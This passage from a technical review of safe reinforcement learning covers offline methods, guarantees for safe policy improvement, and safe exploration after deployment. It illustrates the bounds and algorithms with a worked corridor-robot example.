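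PROCO was tested by adding it to three existing algorithms on 17 simulated tasks. All unsafe data was removed from these tasks, except for the 100 examples used to check the cost function.

| Algorithm | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO | Reward, alone | Reward, with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

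The three algorithms perform well when the data contain many violations, so their failure here shows how much they rely on those violations. The agents became safer but earned much less reward. Reward is scaled so that the worst recorded trajectory scores 0 and the best scores 1. FISOR with PROCO scored 0.03 or less in 5 of the 15 tasks it solved safely. Some of these agents may have been safe because they did almost nothing.

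Removing the dynamics model, the instruction to be strict, or the check against data made PROCO much less safe. Results were also safer with o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro as the language model than with DeepSeek R1. When Xue and colleagues put the unsafe data back, PROCO kept a clear safety advantage until all of it was restored. At that point, PROCO gave more safety but less reward.

### The survival instinct

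An agent can also behave safely without any information about danger. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on recorded data after setting every reward to zero, replacing it with a random number, or reversing its sign. On a simulated hopping robot that has to move forward without falling, these agents often did better than the policy that collected the data. In a few cases they did better than agents trained with the correct reward.

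This happens because the recordings stop when the robot falls. A pessimistic learner avoids behaviour that the recordings don't cover, so it prefers behaviour that it can continue for a long time within the recorded data. For a hopping robot, that means staying upright, which is most of the task. Li and colleagues call this preference a survival instinct.

The proof first shows that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm loses little compared with any policy that stays within the data, whatever the rewards outside the data are. This holds even if every step outside carries a large penalty λ, so the algorithm cannot spend much time there. For example, suppose recorded rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is 0.9, and the algorithm loses at most 1. Recorded rewards can make the discounted returns of two policies differ by at most 20, so the discounted number of steps outside the data is at most (20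 + 1)/λ, or 0.021 if λ is 1,000. The agent therefore behaves as if it were solving a constrained Markov decision process whose constraint is to stay within the data.

This makes the agent safe if the data contain only safe states and some safe policy can stay among them indefinitely. For the agent to perform well despite a wrong reward, the data must also cover what the best policy does and have what Li and colleagues call a positive bias. With this bias, any policy that stays within the data and does well under the wrong reward also does well under the true one.

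The corridor recordings meet the condition for safety but lack the positive bias. With all rewards set to zero, a pessimistic robot would never go beyond position 4, but it would have no reason to prefer position 4 to position 0.

Given the condition for safety, removing unsafe steps from a dataset may not be enough. If the recordings stop just before an accident, an agent that only copies the recorded actions can reach a point where braking no longer helps. A pessimistic agent that plans far ahead can avoid this if it treats what comes after the recording as unknown, rather than treating the cutoff as a normal finish.

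Li and colleagues tested this by removing every step with a safety cost from the data for a set of safety tasks and training two strongly pessimistic algorithms on the rest. Costs were generally low, except on tasks that involved moving in a circle, and the algorithms performed about as well as the best specialised method for each task. This seems to conflict with the failures that Xue and colleagues found on data without violations, but the two studies tested different algorithms. No direct comparison shows whether stronger pessimism would have made PROCO unnecessary, and Li and colleagues describe their safety results as preliminary.

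### How survival can hide a failure to learn

If an agent scores well with the wrong reward, a good score with the right reward is weak evidence that it has learned the task. This affects some of the D4RL walking and running results quoted earlier. In most of the datasets for the hopping robot and the two-legged walker, longer trajectories have higher scores because episodes end when the robot falls. The half-cheetah's trajectories all have the same length, and agents trained on its data with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation.

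Results were also worse when several policies had produced the data, because the agent then had many ways to survive without doing the task. Varied data can therefore be a disadvantage if the rewards are unreliable. Yarats and colleagues found that exploratory data helped, but their agents learned from correct rewards.

Li and colleagues suggest training every algorithm with wrong rewards as a control. They estimate a dataset's bias by dividing the best achievable score by the gap between that score and the worst score from training with a wrong reward. If the best score is 100 and the worst is 90, the estimate is 10, whereas a worst score of 50 gives an estimate of 2. A high estimate means an algorithm could do well on that dataset while ignoring the reward.

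### What benchmarks can show about missing hazards

A policy with a good safety score may still cause serious accidents. Xue and colleagues count a task as safe if the average total cost per episode is no more than 10, although the stated aim is zero. They test each policy for 20 episodes. Even if none has a violation, the true violation rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Neither standard would be strict enough for a robot that breaks when it falls.

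Benchmarks can still show whether a method uses limited information well. Researchers can withhold accidents from the learner, run the trained policy in a simulator, and count the violations. The PROCO experiments show that an agent can avoid a hazard that barely appears in its data if someone describes the hazard correctly, but they do not test what happens when nobody knows about the hazard.

To test that, researchers would have to leave a hazard out of the data, the description and the examples used for checking. An agent might still pass because it stayed close to its data or because its assumptions happened to suit that environment. But as in the two-corridor example, it could not have detected the hazard from its data.

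## What guarantees that a new policy is no worse than the old one?

Running a new policy is the surest way to find out whether it is better than the old one, but a bad policy may do damage before anyone can stop it. Researchers have therefore looked for guarantees that can be established before the new policy runs. Most of these guarantees compare the two policies' expected returns, so they limit harm only if the reward accounts for it.

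### The performance difference lemma

The advantage of an action measures how much better it is to take that action once and then follow the old policy than to follow the old policy throughout:

A_old(s, a) = Q_old(s, a) − V_old(s).

The performance difference lemma expresses the gain from a new policy as a sum of such advantages. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, take it from work by Sham Kakade and John Langford in 2002. In the notation used here, it reads

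J(π_new) − J(π_old) = Σ_{s,a} d_new(s, a) A_old(s, a) / (1 − γ),

where d_new is the new policy's visit distribution. To see why it holds, note that A_old(s_t, a_t) is the average of r_t + γ V_old(s_{t+1}) − V_old(s_t). If we add these terms along a trajectory of the new policy, weighting step t by γ^t, all the values cancel except V_old(s₀). What remains is the new policy's return minus the old one's.

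Suppose the corridor robot's current policy, which moves it to position 2 and keeps it there, would also keep it in place if it started beyond position 2. A step forward from position 2 or beyond then has an advantage of 9. Under the policy that moves the robot to position 4, it takes two such steps, at times 2 and 3, so the gain over the current policy is 9 × (0.81 + 0.729) = 13.9. This matches the difference between the returns of 31.0 and 17.1 calculated earlier.

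The difficulty is that the average runs over the states that the new policy visits, and the old policy may never have been there. Practical methods therefore average over the old policy's states instead:

Ĝ(π_new) = Σ_s d_old(s) Σ_a π_new(a | s) A_old(s, a) / (1 − γ).

In the corridor, the old policy spends 81% of its discounted time at position 2. Ĝ is therefore 0.81 × 9 / 0.1 = 72.9 for every policy that always steps forward from there, whether it stops at 3, at 7 or on the weak floor at 8. The true gains are 7.3, 29.9 and 34.2. The estimate is too high because the old policy stays at position 2, while each new policy leaves after one step. It is the same for all three policies because they differ only in states that the old policy never visits.

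### Mixing in a little of the new policy

If the new policy differs only slightly from the old one, it will mostly visit the same states. Kakade and Langford used this idea in conservative policy iteration. At each step, the new policy follows a candidate policy with a small probability m and the old policy otherwise:

π_new(a | s) = (1 − m) π_old(a | s) + m π_cand(a | s).

The chance that the candidate has not yet chosen an action after t steps is (1 − m)^t, and until it does, the agent visits the same states as before. This leads to the bound

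J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ m Ĝ(π_cand) − 2m²γε / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γm)],

where ε is the size of the candidate's largest average advantage, positive or negative, in any state. For small m, the gain grows in proportion to m and the penalty in proportion to m², so a small enough step is certain to help whenever Ĝ is positive.

For the candidate that walks to position 4, ε is 9. With m = 3%, the bound guarantees a gain of 1.0, and the actual gain is 2.1. With m = 10%, the bound is already negative, even though switching completely to the candidate would gain 13.9.

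These figures assume that we know the advantages at positions 3 and 4. If we know only that rewards lie between 0 and 10, then values lie between 0 and 100, and ε could be as large as 100. The best m is then about 0.2%, with a guaranteed gain of only 0.075. The guarantee needs no data from unvisited states because it allows for the worst that could happen there and keeps visits rare. But the limits on the reward must cover that worst case, and a robot that cracks the floor may cause far more damage than a reward of 0 represents.

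### Trust regions

Mixing is inconvenient with neural networks, because the agent would have to keep every network it has mixed in. Trust-region methods instead allow any new policy that stays close to the old one. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as they differ. A theorem from the 2015 paper on trust region policy optimisation, which Mani and colleagues restate, guarantees

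J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ Ĝ(π_new) − [4γ / (1 − γ)²] · D_max · A_max.

D_max is the largest divergence between the two policies in any state, and A_max is the size of the largest advantage. The factor in square brackets is 360 for γ = 0.9 and 39,600 for γ = 0.99, so the bound permits only very small changes to the policy.

In the corridor, the bound permits no improvement. If the new policy steps forward from position 2 with probability q, Ĝ is 72.9q. The divergence is at least q, because the old policy never takes that step, so the penalty is at least 360 × 9 × q = 3,240q, which exceeds Ĝ for any q > 0. The bound is more useful when the old policy already acts with some randomness. The divergence then shrinks with the square of the change, so the bound permits a small enough improvement.

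Practical versions lose the strict guarantee for several reasons. Mani and colleagues explain that the maximum divergence over all states is intractable, so algorithms limit the average divergence over the states the old policy visits. If the old policy never goes to position 3, this average does not include any change there, even though that change determines what the robot does after its first new step. The algorithms also approximate the objective and the divergence with simpler functions and estimate advantages from limited data.

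Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular successor, removes the incentive to push the ratio π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s) outside a chosen range, but doesn't impose a strict limit. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) note in *Deep SPI* that strictly enforcing such a range is much harder.

### Improvement from smoothness

Another approach measures the change in the policy's parameters θ. It assumes that the gradient of the return is Lipschitz with constant L, so that moving the parameters by a distance x changes the gradient by at most Lx. This regularity assumption concerns similar policies rather than similar states. For any change Δ in the parameters, it gives

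J(θ + Δ) ≥ J(θ) + ∇J(θ) · Δ − (L/2) ‖Δ‖².

The middle term is the first-order estimate of the gain, and the last term is the most that curvature could reduce that gain. If Δ = α∇J(θ), the guaranteed gain is α‖∇J‖² − (L/2)α²‖∇J‖². It is largest at α = 1/L, where it equals ‖∇J‖²/(2L).

In practice, the agent has only an estimate g of the gradient. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, show how to allow for its error. If the error is at most e, with e smaller than ‖g‖, then ∇J · g is at least ‖g‖(‖g‖ − e). The best step and its guaranteed gain are

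α = (1/L)(1 − e/‖g‖) and (‖g‖ − e)² / (2L).

Suppose the estimated gradient has norm ‖g‖ = 2, its error is at most e = 0.5, and the smoothness constant is L = 10. A step of size α then gains at least 3α − 20α². This bound is largest at α = 0.075, where the guaranteed gain is 0.1125. With an exact gradient of the same norm, the best step size would be 0.1 and the guaranteed gain would be 0.2. Doubling the step size from 0.075 to 0.15 reduces the guaranteed gain to zero. If the error could be as large as the estimate itself, no step size would guarantee a gain.

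### Where the constant comes from

A Lipschitz constant for a floor requires knowledge of the floor, but L here can come from the form of the policy. Papini and colleagues call a class of policies smoothing if three quantities have fixed limits in every state, whatever the parameters. These are the average length of ∇ log π(a | s), its average squared length, and the average size of the matrix of second derivatives of log π(a | s). If the limits are ψ, κ and ξ, and no reward is larger in size than R, then

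L = [R / (1 − γ)²] · [2γψ² / (1 − γ) + κ + ξ].

The formula contains nothing about how the environment moves from state to state, so it covers states that nobody has visited.

One smoothing class is the Gaussian policy, which draws its action from a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of state features and whose standard deviation σ is fixed. With R = 1, σ = 1, γ = 0.9 and features of length at most 1, L is about 1,350 and the safe step is about 0.0007. Halving σ makes L four times as large, and raising γ to 0.99 instead increases L to about 1.3 million. Large random actions are dangerous near a hazard, but reducing σ to make them less likely also shrinks the safe step.

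The number of trajectories also matters. For GPOMDP, a standard gradient estimator, Papini and colleagues bound the variance with N long trajectories by

κR² / [N(1 − γ)³],

which is 1,000/N in this example. By Chebyshev's inequality, the error is then at most √(1,000/(δN)) with probability 1 − δ. They show that the guaranteed gain per trajectory is largest when the agent collects enough data to bring this error down to half the length of the estimated gradient, and then takes a step of 1/(2L).

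With ‖g‖ = 2 and δ = 5%, the update needs 20,000 trajectories and guarantees a gain of about 0.0004, when returns range from −10 to 10. The gradient is shorter near a good policy, and at a length of 0.2 the update would need 2 million trajectories. The 5% chance of failure applies to each update, so a long run needs a smaller δ, and halving δ doubles the data needed.

These are worst-case figures. Much larger steps may work well in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover them. The improvement that the theorem guarantees is also tiny in the combination lock, where a random policy's gradient is close to zero.

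### Deciding from fixed data

The methods above can collect new trajectories after each update. With a fixed dataset, one option is high-confidence off-policy evaluation, which Galesloot and colleagues trace to Philip Thomas and coauthors. It uses importance sampling to compute a lower confidence bound on a candidate policy's return. A practitioner can then keep the old policy unless this bound exceeds the old policy's return.

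In the earlier two-step example, the old policy reached position 4 in 25% of runs and the target policy would do so in 64%. No weight exceeds 2.56. If the weighted average is exactly 0.64, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives a lower limit of 0.33 from 100 recorded runs with 95% confidence. From 50 runs the limit is 0.20, which is below the old policy's 0.25 and so too low to justify the switch. If success required ten steps forward, the same test would need about 1.6 million runs.

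SPIBB, short for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, avoids judging whole trajectories. Romain Laroche and coauthors introduced it in 2019. It compares actions state by state, as follows:

1. Count how often each action appears in each state of the data.
2. If an action's count is no higher than a threshold, keep the probability that the old policy gave it.
3. Give the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value.
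4. Recalculate the values for the new policy, and repeat until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the old policy is the controller that produced the corridor recordings. At position 3 it steps forward 80% of the time and stays put 20% of the time, and the threshold is 20. With 50 recorded visits, the data contain about 40 steps forward and 10 stays. Staying is too rare to judge, so it keeps its 20%. That leaves 80% for stepping forward, so the policy doesn't change even if the data suggest that stepping forward is much better. With 200 visits, the counts are about 160 and 40. Both actions pass the threshold, and the new policy always steps forward.

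SPIBB can change the policy in a state with two actions only if both have enough data. If a state has three actions and only one is rare, SPIBB can move probability between the two common actions while keeping the rare one's probability unchanged.

At position 4, the controller never stepped forward, so SPIBB keeps that probability at zero. Here it behaves like a pessimistic algorithm, but it treats rare mistakes differently. Suppose another controller worked as far as position 7 and stepped onto the weak floor in 1% of its visits there, or about three times in 300 visits. A pessimistic algorithm would avoid the step, while SPIBB would keep taking it 1% of the time, even if the floor cracked every time.

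The tolerated loss ζ depends on the threshold, and Galesloot and colleagues point out that a tight guarantee needs a prohibitive amount of data for every state and action. Their experiments used thresholds of 3 and 7. By Hoeffding's inequality, three samples estimate a probability only to within 0.78 at 95% confidence, so thresholds this low are practical choices that don't provide a tight guarantee.

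### Bounding the policy and the model together

Counting visits to individual states doesn't work for camera images. Delgrange and colleagues replace the counts with a learned model of the environment and limit how far the policy may move between rounds of data collection. They address two problems:

- The model may be badly wrong where the old policy rarely went. In their example, it predicts a reward of 20 in a region where every true reward is negative, and the agent heads straight there.
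- The network may represent two different states as one because they had similar values under the old policy. An action that is excellent in the first state and disastrous in the second can then look good in both.

Let ρ be the largest ratio π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s). The new policy is then at most ρ^t times as likely as the old one to follow any given path of t steps. Discounting weights step t by γ^t, so the model's average error on the old policy's data can bound its error under the new policy as long as γρ is less than 1. The theorem guarantees

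true gain ≥ gain predicted by the model − ζ,

ζ = T · (E_R/γ + K_V E_P) · [1/(1/ρ − γ) + 1/(1 − γ)].

Here T is the old policy's average episode length, and E_R and E_P are the model's average errors in predicting the reward and the next state. K_V limits how quickly values change between states in the model. The theorem also requires that γ exceeds 1/2, that episodes always end, that the model doesn't spread nearby states apart too quickly, and that the representation stays fixed during the update.

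Suppose γ = 0.9, ρ = 1.05 and K_V = 10, and episodes last 20 steps. If the model predicts rewards exactly and positions with an average error of 1 millimetre, ζ is about 5.8. The update is then certain to help only if the model predicts a gain of more than 5.8.

With γ = 0.99, ρ must stay below 1.0101, so an action's probability could rise from 50% to at most 50.5% in one update. The method also keeps the probability of an action at zero if the old policy never takes it. The agent therefore has to start with a policy that occasionally tries every action, which the corridor robot's current policy does not.

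The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, doesn't strictly enforce the limit. It uses PPO's objective and subtracts the model's errors from the estimated advantages, which discourages the agent from choosing actions whose outcomes the model predicts badly. PPO implementations commonly clip the ratio of new to old action probabilities at 1.1 or 1.2, well above what the theorem allows at γ = 0.99. The experiments are therefore evidence that the idea is useful, but they don't show that the guarantee held.

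In a small maze, two branches ended in cells where moving right was always acceptable. Moving up earned a large bonus in the common branch and a much larger penalty in the rare one. PPO represented both cells as the same state and learned always to move right, earning a return of about 4.8. DeepSPI learned to distinguish the cells and earned about 8. On 57 Atari games, with the previous action repeated at random 30% of the time, DeepSPI scored higher overall than PPO and a version of PPO that learned a model without limiting its effect on the policy. But a variant of DeepSPI that updated the policy only on imagined trajectories, which is closer to what the theorem describes, had a lower median score than either PPO version.

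### Adding a shield

None of these methods directly limits the chance of entering a dangerous state. Galesloot and colleagues add such a limit to SPIBB with a shield, a filter that removes actions before the agent can choose them. Someone has to specify which states are unsafe, which target the agent should reach and which transitions are possible, while the probabilities of those transitions come from the data.

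For every possible transition, the method computes an interval that should contain its true probability. It then calculates each action's failure probability in the worst case the intervals allow, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Failure means entering an unsafe state before reaching the target, or never reaching it. The shield blocks an action if this probability is at or above a threshold θ. The method removes blocked actions from the old policy, shares their probability equally among the remaining actions, and runs SPIBB on the result.

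With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals are correct at once. In that case, every permitted action has a true failure probability of at most θ, provided that the agent acts safely from then on. This requires at least one permitted action in every state. Narrow intervals also need a lot of data. With 1,000 possible transitions and 90% confidence overall, 500 samples of an action determine the probability of each outcome only to within 0.10.

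The guarantee does not account for risks that the agent has already taken, so the total risk can exceed θ. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of failure and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, with a perfectly safe route still available. A shield with θ = 20% permits the action every time. An agent that takes it ten times before using the safe route fails 65% of the time. The improvement guarantee also compares the new policy with the shielded version of the old one, which may earn less reward than the original.

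The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. With little data, the shielded methods generally did better than the same methods without a shield, and the difference was greatest in the worst 1% of runs. In a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states, the worst ten shielded runs averaged higher than all the unshielded runs together at every dataset size. Part of this advantage may come from the extra information about unsafe states and possible transitions.

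On a frozen lake, a negative return indicated a risk of falling into a hole, and the shielded agents almost never earned one. With small datasets, however, they stayed safe but did not reach the goal. In the corridor, a shield with information about the weak floor could block the step from 7 to 8, but SPIBB would still stop the robot at position 4.

### Why a better return can hide more harm

The performance difference lemma also applies to cost. Replacing rewards with costs gives the exact change in expected cost between the old policy and the new one. The lemma does not guarantee that a policy with higher expected reward will have no higher expected cost, so an agent that must stay within a cost budget needs a separate bound on cost.

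Many methods instead combine reward and cost into a single objective,

J_λ(π) = J_r(π) − λ [J_c(π) − d],

where λ is the price of harm and d is the safety budget. Suppose λ is 10, the budget is 0.05 and the old policy's expected cost is 0.04. An update that adds 5 to the reward and 0.3 to the cost raises J_λ by 2, so it counts as an improvement. But the cost is now 0.34, nearly seven times the budget. Primal-dual methods respond by raising λ, which makes harm more expensive in later updates but comes too late for the policy that has just run.

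Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) applies trust-region bounds to reward and cost separately, and its exact update keeps every policy within the cost limit. But Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, point out that this update takes a lot of computation, and that the approximation used in practice may break the limit during training. Mani and colleagues use a more informal method, which finds a nearby policy that should perform worse and then uses the gradient at that policy to update the current one. In a simplified analysis, this gives rare unsafe actions more influence on the update. The paper reports better safety and task performance, but the method doesn't guarantee that each new policy stays within the cost limit.

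Mestres and colleagues aim for an "anytime" guarantee, which means that every policy along the way must keep within the limit. Let V_c(θ) = J_c(θ) − d, so that a negative value means the policy is within budget. At each update, their algorithm chooses the direction x that is closest to the reward gradient and satisfies

a V_c(θ) + ∇V_c(θ) · x + (b/2) ‖x‖² ≤ 0,

and then changes the parameters by hx. The constants a and b control how cautious the update is. If L_c is the Lipschitz constant of the cost gradient, the step size h must be below both 1/a and b/L_c. The squared term plays the same role as the curvature term in the smoothness bound for rewards.

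Suppose a policy has a single parameter, and increasing it raises both reward and cost at a rate of 1. If V_c = −0.1, a = 1 and b = L_c = 10, ordinary gradient ascent would use x = 1, but the rule limits x to 0.073. For any permitted h, the cost stays within the budget even in the worst case. Once V_c reaches zero, x is zero too, and the parameter stops changing. With more parameters, the policy could still improve in directions that don't raise the cost.

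The algorithm estimates costs and gradients from trajectories. With enough trajectories, a policy that appears to be within one limit stays within it after an update with probability at least 1 − 2δ, and the algorithm can also correct a policy that is slightly over the limit. For q limits and H updates, the probability that every policy stays within every limit is at least 1 − 2qHδ. For this bound to reach 95% with one limit and 100 updates, δ must be at most 0.00025.

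Some of the trajectories may come from other policies, including ones recorded before training began, but the importance weights can greatly increase the number of episodes needed. The theorem requires every policy to give every action a probability above some minimum ν. In the worst case, if ν is 0.1 and episodes last ten steps, learning from other policies requires 10^20 times as many episodes as learning from the current one. Mestres and colleagues also prove a much tighter bound for policies with similar parameters, so the agent's own recent trajectories are likely to be far more useful than those of a very different controller.

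The minimum probability ν also restricts which safety limits the robot can meet. Under every policy the theorem covers, the robot must sometimes step forward, even from position 7. If episodes last long enough for it to reach that position, its expected cost is above zero, so the method can't guarantee that the floor never cracks.

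## How can an agent go beyond its data without breaking its safety limits?

An agent that learns pessimistically from the corridor recordings walks to position 4 and stays there. Its new trajectories also cover only positions 0 to 4, so it never gets a reason to be less pessimistic about position 5. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, call this a paradox, because the pessimism that makes the first deployment safe also keeps the agent from collecting the data it needs to improve. Dropping the pessimism would bring back the original danger. Better offline training may not help either. Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *FOSP*, cite earlier findings that the more effective a method is offline, the worse its policy does when training continues in the real environment.

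Several methods let the agent explore after deployment, with a cautious fallback policy that can take over. This policy usually comes from passive data or a simulator.

### Small deviations from a safe controller

García and Fernández developed an early method of this kind. Their agent first copies a safe but mediocre controller by storing states together with the controller's actions. When the agent is close to a stored state, it treats its current state as known and adds a little random noise to the stored action. In an unknown state, the original controller takes over until the agent reaches a known state again. The agent learns only from episodes that earn nearly as much reward as the best one so far.

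In a simulated parking task, the original controller took the long way round an obstacle. The agent first shortened this route, then found a better one on the other side of the obstacle, and eventually discarded the states along the old route.

The amount of noise affected how much the agent learned and how often it failed. A simulated helicopter never crashed with noise of up to 0.0009, but the agent's total reward over 5,000 episodes was about −180 million. With ten times as much noise, the total improved to −76 million, but the helicopter sometimes crashed. In a pole-balancing task, too much noise led to more failures and less reward.

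In this approach, the controller takes over only after the agent has entered an unknown state, which is too late if the corridor robot is already moving too fast to stop. The method also relies on the environment staying as predictable as it was when the agent copied the controller. In the parking task, stronger random disturbances to the steering caused repeated collisions even when the agent added no noise of its own.

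Later methods predict danger before the agent acts. In *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), for example, a robot uses a learned model to predict the cost of the next few steps and switches to a recovery policy if that cost is too high. Looking a few steps ahead may not be enough for a robot that needs a long distance to brake. SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, instead estimates the cost of all future steps.

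### How SOOPER decides when to fall back

SOOPER starts with a conservative policy, which its developers call the prior policy, and a model of the environment that also estimates its own uncertainty u(s, a). It uses both to calculate a pessimistic cost for each action:

Q_cost(s, a) = E[ Σ_k γ^k ( c(s_k, a_k) + λ u(s_k, a_k) ) ].

The average is over model trajectories that start in state s with action a and then follow the prior policy. As in MOPO, λ sets the weight of the uncertainty penalty, but here the penalty raises the estimated cost instead of lowering the reward.

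Let C_t be the discounted cost the agent has incurred before step t, and d the safety budget. The agent may take the action a_t that its exploring policy proposes if

C_t + γ^t Q_cost(s_t, a_t) < d.

The agent can explore only while it could still stay within its safety limit by behaving cautiously for the rest of the episode. Otherwise, the prior policy chooses the action.

Suppose the corridor robot incurs small costs for straining the floor, and its budget is 1. By step 5 it has used 0.4. The model predicts a further cost of 0.5 if the robot steps forward and then follows the prior policy, and the uncertainty penalty adds 0.6. With γ = 0.9, γ^5 is 0.59, so the total is 0.4 + 0.59 × 1.1 = 1.05. This is over the budget, so the prior policy takes over. In a later episode, data from nearby positions have reduced the penalty to 0.4. The total is now 0.4 + 0.59 × 0.9 = 0.93, so the robot may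 take the step.

SOOPER repeats the following cycle:

1. Run one episode in the real environment with the switching rule, and record the trajectory.
2. Update the model with all the trajectories so far.
3. Recalculate the pessimistic costs.
4. Train a new exploring policy inside the model.

In the last step, an imagined trajectory ends as soon as the switching rule would hand control to the prior policy. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would earn from that point. Suppose the prior policy walks the corridor robot back to position 4 and keeps it there. From position 7 this earns at most 45.6, whereas staying at 7 earns 70. The exploring policy therefore learns to avoid steps that trigger the switch, without any explicit safety constraint in its training.

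The exploring policy also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Without the bonus, the agent would choose the best policy it can already certify as safe, and might never collect the data needed to certify a better one. The agent can be this optimistic inside the model because mistakes there do no damage and the switching rule remains pessimistic in the real environment.

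### What the theorems promise

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. It assumes that:

- the environment's randomness is normally distributed noise added to the next state;
- the dynamics, reward and cost are Lipschitz with known constants, and the dynamics have a known norm bound of the kind that SafeOpt needs;
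- the true dynamics lie within the model's error bars for every state and action, in every episode;
- the prior policy is within budget under every model that initially seems plausible, and from every state its true expected cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy.

The main proof also assumes the reward and cost functions are known. Wendl and colleagues outline an extension to learned functions, which needs valid error bars for those functions too.

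A second theorem shows that the agent's total loss of reward over N episodes, compared with the best safe policy, is at most of the order of Γ^3.5 √N. Here Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. If Γ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would double the bound on the total loss and halve the bound on the average loss per episode. But Γ usually grows with N, and the theorem guarantees a shrinking average only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N.

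The safety guarantee limits average discounted cost, so it can allow accidents late in an episode. Suppose each step on the weak floor costs 1, γ is 0.9 and the budget is 0.05. From step 29 onwards, a single step onto the weak floor adds less than 0.05 to the discounted cost, so the rule could allow it even if the floor were certain to crack. Setting the budget to zero wouldn't help, because the total must be strictly below the budget and the exploring policy would never act. Wendl and colleagues list limits on particular states as future work.

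### SOOPER in simulation and on a real car

Wendl and colleagues first trained prior policies in simulators whose physics differed from the test environment's, for example in the length of a pole or the strength of a motor. SOOPER then continued learning in the test environment. It stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks, and no other method that also did so achieved clearly higher reward. In another test, they trained the prior policy on 2 million recorded steps of a navigation task, using MOPO with an added cost constraint. SOOPER again stayed within the limit and outperformed the other methods.

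In the hardware test, a fast remote-controlled car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of a prior policy from a simulator and stayed within the cost limit. It also improved safely on a prior policy trained from 25,000 recorded steps (about ten minutes of driving) on the real car.

In most of the simulations, the researchers averaged the cost over 128 trajectories, so individual trajectories may have exceeded the limit. The car's limit applied to total cost, which rose with the speed of a collision, so it did not forbid touching the tyres.

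Further experiments show that the prior policy matters for learning as well as safety. When the researchers halved the size of the goal in the navigation task and replaced the fallback with a simple braking rule, the robot remained safe but learned more slowly. When the exploring policy had to start from scratch, it failed to learn the task in 200 episodes. In two other tasks, the researchers let imagined trajectories continue past the switch to the prior policy. The exploring policy then got no signal that it was triggering the fallback, and costs remained high.

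Cao and colleagues also keep the old offline policy and add a new one to it. Their agent chooses between the two policies' actions at random, favouring those with higher estimated values, rather than by a fixed switching rule. They report almost no safety cost in simulation, and a real robot arm adapted to new safety constraints after a few trials.

### ActSafe: learning the dynamics before the task

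*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) separates exploration from the task. In the first phase, the agent ignores the reward and considers only policies that would stay within the cost budget under every plausible model. From these, it chooses the one expected to pass through the most uncertain states. The new data narrow the range of plausible models, so the agent can certify more policies. In the second phase, it maximises reward among the certified policies.

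The theorem makes similar assumptions about smoothness and noise, and requires at least one policy that is safe from the start. With high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of both phases. After enough exploration, the agent also finds a policy within ε of the best one it could reach by expanding the safe set a given number of times. The theorem doesn't guarantee any reward before then, so the agent may perform the task arbitrarily badly while it explores. The theorem also requires many episodes. The number grows with the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64.

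Using Gaussian process models, ActSafe explored for ten episodes on two small control tasks without incurring any safety cost. A version that planned with the average prediction and ignored uncertainty broke the safety limits but earned more reward afterwards.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks and first let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps without penalising unsafe behaviour, because they consider it impractical to ensure safety with an untrained network and no other prior knowledge. After this warm-up, ActSafe broke the limits much less than the methods they compared it with. On three tasks with rare rewards, it exceeded the limit only once. The warm-up was less than 5% of the data, but the model could learn from dangerous behaviour during it, so the experiment is weak evidence about an agent whose recordings contain no accidents.

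### Adjusting two numbers after deployment

An agent can also keep its neural network fixed after deployment and adjust only the target reward and target cost it is given. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) uses a policy that takes these targets as inputs. The policy learns offline which actions led to which total rewards and costs in the recorded trajectories. The actual totals often differ from the targets, so setting the target cost equal to the safety limit may produce a policy that exceeds the limit.

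PLS starts with a pair of targets known to be safe and measures the actual reward and cost. It then uses a Gaussian process and a Lipschitz constant to determine which other targets are safe to try, much as SafeOpt does.

The table compares the default targets with those PLS chose on four of the nine simulated tasks. A cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Task | Default targets (reward, cost) | PLS (reward, cost) |
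|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, circling | 0.47, 2.23 | 0.41, 0.77 |
| Drone, circling | 0.60, 1.12 | 0.59, 0.90 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 0.72, 0.90 | 0.78, 0.77 |
| Hopping robot with a speed limit | 0.68, 0.12 | 0.83, 0.42 |

PLS corrected the two unsafe policies and used some of the hopping robot's spare budget to earn more reward. It met the limit on all nine tasks, while each of the six other methods exceeded it on at least one.

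If the initial targets are safe and the Gaussian process and its constants are correct, every pair of targets PLS tries is safe with high probability. The guarantee covers expected cost over an episode, and Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few unsafe deployments may still occur in practice. PLS also finds nearly the best targets, but the resulting policy isn't guaranteed to be close to the best.

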